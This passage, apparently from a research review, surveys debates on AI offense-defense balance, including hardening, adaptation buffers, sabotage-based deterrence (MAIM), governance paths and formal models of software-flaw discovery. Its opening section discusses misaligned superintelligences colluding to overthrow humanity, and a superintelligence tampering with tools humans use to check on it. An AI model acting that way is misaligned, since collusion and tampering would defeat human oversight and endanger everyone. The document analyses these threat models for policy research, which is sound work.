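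Having many AIs would help only if they kept each other in check. Finnveden argued that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Buying AI from different companies may not prevent this because, as Abram Demski pointed out in a comment, even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

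Davidson asked why the AIs would make deals with each other rather than with people. A single defector could expose the plot, and people can offer a reward backed by courts and contracts. AIs that are breaking the law to seize power have no court to enforce their promises to each other, and Davidson compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they win. He added that the reward for defecting needn't be huge if the AI cares less about each further gain.

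Finnveden answered that the AIs wouldn't have to trust each other's promises if they arranged for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He also thought it less than 50 percent likely that people would offer AIs a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Thane Ruthenis, also replying in the thread, argued that people couldn't enforce any deal with a superintelligence, because it would tamper with any tools it gave them to check on it.

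Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals while humans might not, though he noted that a handful of people would be enough to make an offer. Nobody has evidence about how such AIs would bargain, so the argument leaves open whether they would cooperate. But it shows that the number of AIs is a poor measure of safety, because ten AIs that share the same hidden goal may protect people no better than one.

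### Defenses that arrive late

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, made a simpler objection to the hope that defensive AI will always stay ahead of destructive AI if AI improves steadily. He asked people with that hope where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions some people develop while talking to chatbots, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even a disaster often fails to produce a defense. After Covid, governments didn't shut down gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, or invest massively in defenses against the next pandemic.

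Two examples can't establish a rule, and Yudkowsky picked cases that suit him. Anthropic's early sharing of Mythos Preview with defenders is a counterexample. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) helps explain the difference. It predicts that single organizations will adopt some defenses as soon as they work and are worth the cost, starting with the governments and large companies that have the most to lose. Other potential victims need someone to build protection into the products everyone uses, which may take regulation. A bank that loses money to hackers will pay for better software, but no single company bears most of the cost of a pandemic.

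Yudkowsky's point is therefore strongest where the people who could pay for a defense aren't the ones who would suffer without it. That includes much of biology, where otto.barten and Martin think attackers are furthest ahead. His point is also a serious problem for any plan to learn from the first attack, because a bad enough one leaves no chance to improve.

### What the critics want instead

The critics agree more about the weaknesses of defense than about what should replace it. Seth Herd, who called hardening a stopgap, thinks the only strategies likely to work in the long run are nonproliferation and a takeover by someone benevolent. otto.barten and Martin want research into a reliable way to pause AI worldwide. Bostrom makes a case for surveillance and global governance but doesn't say whether they would be desirable overall. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology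 might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way.

Such a mistake could last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how rapid technological growth could lead to a global government, either because one country or coalition becomes stronger than the rest of the world combined or because the major powers agree to create such a government. Its constitution might stay in force for an extremely long time, because the government would have no competing states and could use AI to help enforce it.

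Some critics propose ways to make surveillance less dangerous. Bostrom suggests a system that works only when several independent parties give permission and reveals only the information an official needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of using AIs as monitors and wiping their memories, so that no person sees most of what they record. Either might reduce abuse, but people would still have to trust whoever built the system.

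Kokotajlo wants less central power than Bostrom's argument might suggest. He agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI isn't the only way forward, but he thinks potential victims can't always be protected well enough to withstand attack. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible. With superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned, even if some weaker ones aren't.

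To achieve this, he wants countries to coordinate on regulating the development of advanced AI. He says this arrangement would be a single hegemon only in the sense that the United Nations Security Council is one, and he thinks it could work even if offense generally beats defense. The comparison is useful because the Council divides power among states that distrust each other. But like the bodies that would run Buterin's hardware pause, the arrangement could still amount to a decisive actor.

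Noah Weinberger, a political science student who replied to him, pointed out that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and that two of them, the United States and China, are racing each other to build advanced AI. A veto makes it harder for one country to turn such a body against the others, but it also lets one country block it from acting. States could negotiate a treaty outside the Council, though the record is mixed. They agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, but after decades of acknowledged danger they have achieved only limited nuclear disarmament. Bostrom draws on this history to argue that the world shouldn't count on reaching an agreement after a threat appears. Governments would therefore have to put Kokotajlo's plan in place before the first disaster, which is the same problem Yudkowsky sees in defenses.

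## The case for hardening together with restraint and deterrence

A third group of writers wants to harden the world while also holding attackers off, some by slowing the spread of dangerous AI and others by threatening any country that races to build it. They disagree about how long this extra protection has to last. If people can drop it once the defenses are up, hardening ends the danger. Otherwise, safety will always depend on whoever enforces the limits or carries out the threats.

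### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could make it much easier for terrorists to attack power grids or release new pathogens, and that one attack could kill millions. But she doesn't think anyone can keep such AI from them indefinitely. Although the best AI model costs more and more to train, matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. Buterin expects a laptop to catch up with a supercomputer in about five years, but Toner thinks it often takes only a couple.

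*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Training it took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At this rate, an ability that cost $100 million to create would cost $1 million after four years. Some people won't need to train a model. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers, and a small team with its own copy of a model can often remove the safeguards cheaply.

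Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner expects lasting controls to become more and more invasive. She writes that if a bomb needed less and less uranium, inspectors would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of it.

She would instead make the most of the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in a leading AI system and its becoming widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can stockpile protective equipment, develop antivirals that work against many viruses, and help power companies rework their security, and much of this work requires no AI.

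Toner suggests two ways to give defenders more time. Companies can keep their newest models private for longer, and she wants no more restriction than that for this purpose. Researchers can also forecast capabilities, for example by testing how much current models help people with the steps of making a bioweapon. A good forecast lets defenders start earlier without restricting anybody.

She doesn't promise that this will work, and she thinks our chances are poor if several new threats arrive within a few years. Somebody might also find a technique that makes models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She doesn't apply the argument to AI takeover either. A hostile AI inside a leading company would have its abilities from the start of the buffer, so delaying public release would do little to hold it back.

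### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use the time. They describe harm from AI as a chain of five links: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Most AI policy addresses the first two links, while adaptation takes those as given and addresses the last three.

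Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal weapon designs. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can threaten prison. Defense makes the attempt fail. The company can train staff to spot fake emails and require a second employee to approve access to the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a theft. The company might keep false designs on its servers so that a foreign buyer can't tell which ones work.

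Hardening is mostly a form of defense, and the framework is useful because it also shows what people can do when defense fails. Backup generators keep a hospital running during a blackout, and engineers who have practiced restarting the grid can do it sooner. But remedy helps much less against the worst attacks. Nobody can compensate the victims of a pathogen that kills most people, so protection against such an attack depends almost entirely on avoidance and defense.

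The framework also doesn't ensure that anyone acts. Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out, and measure the results, but they point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### Whether the buffer is long enough

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that public models trail the best ones by a few months at most, which suggests a very short buffer. Hardening can take far longer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that the software in power and water systems sometimes goes unpatched for years or even decades. Some systems can't stop running long enough for an update. Others use programs whose maker went out of business, or must stay compatible with old equipment.

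Developers can make better use of a short buffer by giving early access to defenders, the people who protect important systems. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Bernardi and colleagues had recommended staged release two years earlier, hoping that leading models could find and fix flaws faster than public models could exploit them. Some people told Toner that with early access, only the best models matter, because defenders with a newer model can always beat attackers with an older one. She thinks this works to some extent in some cases.

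Early access to a new model gives defenders a head start on fixing the flaws it can find. A bank that gets the model six months before criminals do can repair flaws they would otherwise discover with it. Early access helps a water plant much less if the plant has nobody to make the repairs or can't shut down for them.

It also stops helping if each generation of models brings new kinds of attack faster than defenders can harden against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new generation arrives every 12 months, becomes public 6 months later, and can do something harmful that the last one couldn't. If defenders need 9 months from its arrival to harden against the new attack, they are exposed for 3 months of every year. If they need 18 months, they are always exposed, because the next kind of attack becomes public just as they finish hardening against the last.

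Extending the buffer from 6 months to 9 would close the gap for the faster defenders, but somebody would have to keep it that long for every later generation. That changes if one round of hardening also works against later attackers. For example, a company can patch its customer database against the flaws that today's models can find, but deleting the records it doesn't need protects them from any future thief.

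So delay leads to lasting security only if the hardening done during one buffer still works against the next generations of attackers. Otherwise defenders need a new delay for each generation, and the falling costs Toner describes make each delay hard to enforce.

### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. They cite as a warning the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War program to intercept nuclear missiles that received a lot of money but never produced a reliable shield. They would spread a technology freely where defense dominates, but restrict it where offense dominates and the harm could be catastrophic.

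Under the plan, governments would track advanced chips and AI companies would guard their models against theft and misuse, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Toner's objection applies to this part of the plan, since nobody can track every group that connects eight chips in a basement. The Knight Institute essay on government intervention adds that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

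For rival states, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect any great power to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the rival controls it or loses control of it. The threatened state would sabotage the project. It could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the model's training, then openly attack data centers with cyberweapons and finally with missiles. If every government expects this, none should try to get far ahead.

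*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, divides the argument into three steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, so it turns to sabotage, and the United States then backs down to avoid a world war. The essay also separates the prediction that this will happen from the recommendation that people try to make it happen. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation is reckless.

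MAIM depends on AI data centers staying vulnerable to attack, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise states not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that security at AI companies would have to be good enough to keep terrorists out but poor enough to let a rival state in. They also ask whether sabotage can work repeatedly, since each side may repair the weaknesses that the last attack exposed. If software in general becomes hard to attack, the quieter kinds of sabotage may stop working, leaving states with mostly missile strikes.

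Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research organization RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike. No obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, so either country might start a war over a misreading. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the threat would not stop the race anyway. Because only the winner gets the prize while everyone shares the risk of ruin, each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other can.

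Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the race creates these tensions whether or not anyone adopts their plan. They propose reducing the danger by having states explain in advance what would provoke them and how they would respond. Their main red line is AI that carries out AI research with no people involved. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and other states seem unwilling to test that threshold.

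This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because everybody notices a national blackout, while companies can automate research gradually and out of sight. If AIs do 60 percent of a laboratory's research in spring and 95 percent by autumn, a foreign government may not know when to object.

Another critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that one country may never gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one. Even they expect MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to verifiable agreements. MAIM is a way to delay superintelligence and does not by itself protect hospitals or power grids.

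### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, relies much more on hardening. The United States and China would publicly promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI and misuse, and keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. Most importantly, it would protect its infrastructure, greatly improve its cybersecurity, and prepare people to keep working through disruption and recover afterward.

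He would also hide, disperse and harden data centers, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues advise. He thinks peace lasted through the Cold War because each side could survive a first strike and hit back. By the same logic, a state that can't destroy its rival's AI has less reason to try. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that fortifies its AI while refusing inspections shows that it means to dominate.

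Which of them is right depends largely on how fast superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps that reach different fields at different times, with years between a discovery and its practical use. If so, no country faces a single moment when it must strike or submit. But if automated research produces a sudden leap, a promise not to interfere could leave the slower country helpless. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for one, would take no comfort from American assurances.

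Mazarr grants that promises alone won't be enough and that fear of a sudden leap could be as destabilizing as a real one. He argues that the other parts of his plan would absorb such a shock, and that neither government currently acts as if a decisive moment were near. Their current behavior is some evidence about the present, but it is little guide to how they would act after a surprising breakthrough.

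Mazarr's equilibrium also sets a lower standard than a defense-dominant one. Each state must be confident that it could survive an attack and retaliate, but many attacks might still succeed. His plan relies mainly on intelligence, hardening and recovery against terrorists whom retaliation can't deter, and it puts few limits on who can get powerful AI.

### How each path might end

Barnett and Scher compare four paths and ask what success would look like on each. Their team at MIRI thinks superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction, and it wants an "off switch," meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. The ratings below are Barnett and Scher's own judgments.

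| Path | How it could end | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a global halt | Careful development resumes once people have good reason to think it safe | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | The United States gains control over AI everywhere | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | One actor takes control, defenses hold, or states verify an agreement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
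| Threatened sabotage | No clear end of its own, though it could lead to an agreed off switch | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher describe a defended world without a decisive actor as one possible outcome of light regulation. They think it might happen but call it reckless to rely on, because defenses would have to be good enough in every relevant domain. They argue this mostly by pointing to biological weapons, which look easier to build than to stop, but they don't test how much hardening could change that.

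Their preferred path, a halt that might last decades, has a similar gap. They call it an incomplete strategy because they leave most of what would happen during it to be worked out later. They do expect the halt to give societies time to adapt to new weapons, which would make it a very long adaptation buffer.

The main objection to a halt is that it needs worldwide enforcement, and whoever controls the world's computing power could abuse it. Barnett and Scher accept this risk and suggest dividing control among several parties. They also admit that better algorithms could let people do dangerous work on chips they already own, which is the problem Toner raises. They hope progress would slow without access to the best AI and equipment, and they suggest dismantling part of the chip industry if necessary.

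Toner's argument counts less against a halt than against permanent controls on terrorists. Stopping the most advanced projects means watching clusters that may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, which she considers much more realistic than watching basements. But if algorithms keep improving, the projects worth stopping will need fewer chips each year. A halt would then be easiest to enforce at first, and people would have to finish the hardening before enforcement began to fail.

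## Whether equal access to better AI favors the defender

Whether people can ever finish hardening depends on what happens as both sides' tools improve. If attackers and defenders always get the same AI at the same time, successful attacks might become rarer, become more common, or stay about as frequent. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, growth on both sides helps the attacker up to a point and the defender after it.

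### How success depends on both sides' spending

Economists use a contest success function, F(A, D), to describe the success an attacker can expect, where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. If burglars who spend $500 on tools can expect to rob three houses on a street where residents spend $200 on locks, then F(500, 200) = 3. An analyst can measure success in houses robbed, territory taken, or wins and losses. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other things people have meant by the offense-defense balance, including the extent of the damage and the difficulty of the attack. Two people may therefore disagree about who has the advantage only because they are measuring different things.

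Garfinkel and Dafoe's first metric, ratio-for-success, fixes how much the attacker wants to achieve (S*). It compares the defender's investment with the smallest attacker investment that achieves this:

ratio-for-success = D ÷ (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

If the street spends $200 on locks and burglars need $400 of tools to rob one house, the ratio is 0.5. A higher number means an easier attack. Their other metric, success-from-a-ratio, fixes the ratio of defensive to offensive investment (R*) and gives the success the attacker can then expect:

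success-from-a-ratio = F(D ÷ R*, D)

When R* is 1, both sides invest the same amount, so this metric suits the case of symmetric access.

Older definitions often treat the balance as a fixed number. Sean Lynn-Jones called it 3 to 1 if a state must spend $3 million on offense to overcome $1 million of a neighbor's defenses, which implies that $6 million is just enough against $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption, so both of their metrics can change as the two sides invest more, even if neither outspends the other. When rising investment makes attacks easier at first and harder later, they call the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

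This matters for AI because a better tool works much like a bigger budget. If both sides have a program that lets an engineer find ten flaws in the time it used to take to find one, each side in effect has ten times as many engineers.

Their model of an invasion shows how the pattern arises. Suppose an attacker can cross a border at ten points, but can fit at most one unit of force at each and needs twice the defender's force there to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 at each point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units across. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at every point, and the attacker can't fit enough force at any of them to break through. Increasing both sides' forces helps the attacker at first, while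 the defender is thin everywhere, but the number of crossing points is fixed, so eventually the defender can hold them all.

### Ten flaws, then a hundred thousand

The software model works the same way, with flaws instead of border crossings. It measures the attacker's success by the number of zero-days the attacker acquires. The system has N flaws, nobody adds new ones, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left. The two sides search independently, so the flaws the defender finds don't help predict which ones the attacker will find.

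The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning A of them or all N, whichever is smaller. The chance that the defender has missed any one of these is (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of zero-days:

F(A, D) = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

With ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker's effort is equal | Attacker effort needed to expect one zero-day |
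|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough |

With ten flaws to find, an attacker and a defender who each find only one will probably find different ones, so the attacker nearly always gets a zero-day. When each finds five, about half of the attacker's discoveries are new to the defender. When each finds nine, the defender has missed only one. With equal effort, the attacker does best when each side finds half of the flaws, so a society that goes from almost no searching to a moderate amount can expect more attacks.

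The percentage of flaws a defender has found is a poor guide to how safe it is. A defender who has found 90 percent of a system's ten flaws has one left, while a defender who has found 99.9 percent of 100,000 flaws has 100 left. An attacker who searches that larger system completely will find all 100, but one who spends only 1,000 units, about 1 percent of what the defender spent, can expect to find one zero-day.

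A zero-day doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because a well-built system may force an intruder to use several flaws in a row. But when one flaw is enough, attacks reliably fail only if the expected number of zero-days is far below one. A large system can therefore be well past the point where more searching starts to help the defender and still be far from defense-dominant.

### Which kinds of attack follow the pattern

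Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together guarantee offensive-then-defensive scaling, though it can also occur without them.

- Local defense superiority: a defender who fully covers a point stops nearly every attack there.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- Gap exploitation: with less investment, the attacker probably gets through at one point or more.
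- Aggregative success: the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it gets through at one.

They apply the conditions to missiles and drone swarms as well as to software, but leave pathogens for future work. The last column of the table is this report's attempt to extend the conditions to pathogens.

| Condition | Software flaws | Missiles fired at a ship | Drone swarms | Pathogens |
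|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local defense superiority | Yes, if defenders fix what they find | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since some agents may have no cure |
| Defensive saturation | Yes, if flaws run out | Doubtful | Plausible | Depends on the defense |
| Gap exploitation | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Aggregative success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if small outbreaks stay small |

Missiles fail the test because defenders can't saturate the sky. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80 percent of the time. If ten missiles come, about two get through. If both sides have ten times as many, about 20 get through. To stop them all, the ship would need enough interceptors to block every path, but they would start colliding with each other long before that. More missiles on both sides therefore keep helping the attacker.

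Drones might do better, because a defensive drone can hover, coordinate with others and destroy several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm could perhaps close off the air around a target, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call plausible but far from certain. Guns may also turn out to matter more than defensive drones, in which case we would learn little from comparing swarms.

Whether defenders could cover every point where a pathogen could attack depends largely on what counts as a point. No vaccine program could cover every possible pathogen, but there are few ways into the body, such as the air people breathe and the water they drink, so saturating those with defenses is easier to imagine. A cure may also be much harder to design than the disease. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins may not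 easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker one designed.

The total harm from infection also isn't the sum of local results, because a single infected traveler can start an epidemic. Whether an outbreak grows depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Outbreaks shrink when this number is below 1, so defenders who keep it there may be able to win without covering every point.

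### Overlapping discoveries

The two sides may find more of the same flaws than they would by chance. If each side finds five of ten flaws and their lists are identical, the attacker has no zero-days, compared with an average of 2.5 when they search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more overlap favors the defender. They thought automated tools might increase it, because two copies of a program are more likely to look in the same places than two people are. The extra overlap could offset the early advantage that more searching gives attackers.

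The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued the opposite about human searchers, saying that finding flaws hardly protects anyone because attackers rarely rediscover what defenders find. His conclusion holds in the model when both sides search very little, but not when the defender can find nearly everything. Overlap is also a limited defense, because an attacker who knows which AI the defender uses can look for the kinds of flaws that AI tends to miss.

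### New flaws and slow repairs

Programmers keep adding flaws to software. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models these flaws as a queue, which each flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In one scenario, AI makes flaws arrive, defenders patch and attackers strike four times as fast. The number of open flaws stays the same, but exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, because attackers still exploit the same share of flaws and four times as many flaws arrive.

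The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI quadruples the supply of flaws. Before AI, the defenders in this example can patch only half as many flaws as arrive. If AI quadrupled the speed of patching and attacking but did not change the supply, they could patch twice as many as arrive. A rough calculation with the same rates gives about 0.1 exploits per unit of time instead of 8.24. Yun and colleagues count the discovery of an old flaw as an arrival, so the supply will probably rise for a while as AI finds old flaws. Whether it stays high depends on how carefully people and AIs write new code.

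Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models discovery and repair separately. In the model, each attacker who targets an unpatched flaw attracts others. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of the group of attackers is below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity. Spare capacity is the rate at which defenders can patch flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear.

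In their example, the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20. The average flaw suffers 34 exploits before somebody patches it. They then double the power of AI on both sides. Discovery rises to 0.50 and spare capacity to 1.20, but the attackers' growth rises to 0.55, faster than discovery. The average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite because a few flaws stay undiscovered for so long, and attract so many attackers, that they raise it without limit. In another version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, the average stays finite.

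The attackers' growth more than triples because Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which new attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave. AI might also help attackers finish faster. If they finish twice as fast too, their growth rate only doubles, to 0.30, and the same formula gives about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than 34. If new flaws also appear twice as fast, the figure returns to 34 because everything has sped up equally. Twofold speedups from AI can therefore help defenders, hurt them or make no difference, depending on which steps they affect.

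A defender is limited by the slower of discovery and repair, so speeding up the other may achieve little. A defender who uses AI to find flaws ten times as fast but patches no faster mainly gets a longer list of unpatched flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, likewise concludes from its own model that AI shrinks the exposed surface only if defenders can turn discoveries into repairs. Early tests of how well AI does this have produced conflicting results. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, while *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found near parity when AI played both roles under the same conditions.

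### When attackers give up

So far the attackers' effort has been fixed in advance, but real attackers can decide that a target isn't worth the trouble. In the model of *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the attacker chooses how hard to search after the defender has invested. It stops searching once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate passes a threshold:

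threshold = value of the attack × attacker's search productivity ÷ cost of the attacker's effort

Suppose AI doubles the defender's rates of discovery and repair, so their product rises fourfold. If AI also doubles the attacker's search productivity, the threshold doubles, and the defender still gains. If AI halves the attacker's costs as well, the threshold also rises fourfold, and neither side gains.

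This result is hopeful because the defender can win without finding every flaw. But the threshold rises with the target's value to the attacker. If a hostile state values a break-in 100 times as much as a thief does, the defender needs 100 times the product to stop the state, for instance by both finding and repairing flaws ten times as fast. An attacker who doesn't care about costs never gives up. The model therefore fits ordinary crime better than the well-funded attackers that a defense-dominant world has to withstand.

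### Entirely new kinds of attack

More searching leads to safety only if the flaws run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe three ways technology can shift the balance between offense and defense. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did. It can change how an existing form works, as machine guns and barbed wire did for invasions. Or it can increase how much both sides invest. Offensive-then-defensive scaling covers only the third.

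Suppose a defender has found and fixed all ten flaws in a system. Someone then invents a technique that turns ten harmless features into new flaws, roughly as Rowhammer did when it let attackers exploit the physics of memory chips. If the attacker spends ten units searching before the defender reacts, it gets ten zero-days. If both start searching together, the attacker's number of zero-days rises and falls as before, peaking when each side has found half of the new flaws.

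If people keep inventing such techniques at a steady pace, Blank is right that defenders can never stop. But if there are only so many ways to attack a computer, each round of repairs brings defenders closer to finishing. The model can't show which is true, because a finite number of flaws is one of its assumptions. It does show that if the flaws are finite and defenders fix them faster than anyone adds more, better tools can eventually end the danger from zero-days rather than just postpone it.

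### When one side is ahead

Even with equal access to AI, defenders may put less effort into using it than attackers do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies that are slow to adopt new technology. The optimistic half of the model assumes that defenders invest. If D is zero, every flaw the attacker finds is a zero-day, so better AI only makes things worse until the flaws run out. A clinic that could subscribe to the best security AI but doesn't is in this position.

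A lead in effort matters a lot, but only until saturation. If a defender has found five of ten flaws, an attacker who doubles its effort and finds ten flaws instead of five doubles its expected zero-days from 2.5 to 5. Once the defender has found all ten, an attacker with a thousand times the budget gets no zero-days. This is the strongest reason to hope that hardening could make a leading power unnecessary, since defenders at that point no longer have to keep up with the attackers' spending.

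Until then, how fast each side improves relative to the other can matter more than it seems to. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models intruders who must pass several layers of defense undetected. If there are five layers and an intruder gets past each one a third of the time, about one attempt in 243 succeeds. If the attacker's tools then improve slightly faster than the defender's, so that it gets past each layer half of the time, one attempt in 32 succeeds. The defender can make up for this by adding three more layers.

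AI companies can influence whether attackers or defenders have the better AI. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory deciding how to release a new model. Publishing it gives both sides the latest abilities, while withholding it from everyone leaves both with the previous generation, so neither choice gives defenders an advantage. Defenders gain an advantage only if the laboratory gives them the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

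Such a lead stays the same in proportion if AI improves at a steady exponential rate but, as Buterin warned, widens if AI improves faster than exponentially. Suppose the leader has an ability of 1.2 and its rival has 1, and that an AI's growth rate is proportional to its ability, so that an AI with an ability of 1 grows at 10 percent a year and one with an ability of 2 grows at 20 percent. After five years the leader has reached 3 and the rival 2. After eight years the leader has reached 30 and the rival 5.

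Throughout this time, the rival reaches each level of ability 20 months after the leader, but the leader can do more and more with those 20 months. So people can agree that one AI is six months behind another and still disagree about whether the one behind could defend anybody.

The effect on security depends on who leads. Here these abilities represent search effort in the system with ten flaws. If the attacker leads, its expected zero-days rise from about 1.1 at the start to 2.4 after five years and 5 after eight, when it has found every flaw and the defender only half. If the defender leads, the attacker's expected zero-days go from about 0.9 to 1.4 and then to zero. Even a trailing defender would find all ten flaws after nine years, but an attacker bent on catastrophe might need only one of the five zero-days it had at year eight. The growth formula can't hold for long, since it soon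 gives the leader infinite ability, but it shows how a small early lead could decide who gets through the dangerous middle period safely.

If AI instead approaches a ceiling, the rival catches up and the leader loses its advantage, whether it is hostile or friendly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that defenders near a ceiling can't rely on having better AI, so their safety depends on whether the technology itself favors attack or defense.

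Buterin's worst case, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, is a sudden jump in technology, such as the invention of nanotechnology or a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. If the jump only helps the attacker search for flaws faster, a system with no flaws left is still safe. But a jump that large might reveal kinds of attack that the defender has never looked for, and fixing every flaw of the kinds already known would not protect against those.

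## How to tell whether defense has the advantage

Only measurement can show whether better AI is actually helping defenders, since theoretical models show only when it would. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier says people ask him all the time whether attackers or defenders are winning on the internet, and that he can give only a "hand-wavy" answer.

Evidence that defense dominates would have to show that well-funded, determined attackers almost always fail, and that they keep failing as their tools improve. Most of the statistics people collect measure something else, such as the number of detected attacks.

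### Whose attack, and on what

In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy argued that the concept of the offense-defense balance was too vague to be useful. Scholars had used it to mean the ease of taking territory, the features of weapons and the benefit of striking first, among other things. Glaser and Kaufmann proposed their cost ratio partly to answer this kind of criticism. They thought critics had exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure, though they accepted that their own approach might raise new objections.

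The ratio is precise, but to calculate it an analyst needs to know what a successful attack would cost, and often nobody has carried one out. If thieves spend $5 million trying to hack a bank and fail, we learn that $5 million wasn't enough, but not whether $6 million would have been.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, thinks that whether defense has the advantage also depends heavily on people. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she grants that complex software helps attackers, because defenders probably can't find every flaw first. But a well-run organization can make up much of the difference by catching common errors before release and scanning its systems continually. She attributes most of offense's apparent advantage to defenders' poor management and attackers' simpler goals.

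Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. Breaking into a computer can be cheap, but to damage the centrifuges, the attackers had to learn how the plant controlled the pressure inside them, and engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down. She concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. The attackers went ahead anyway because they valued stopping the program at far more than the attack cost.

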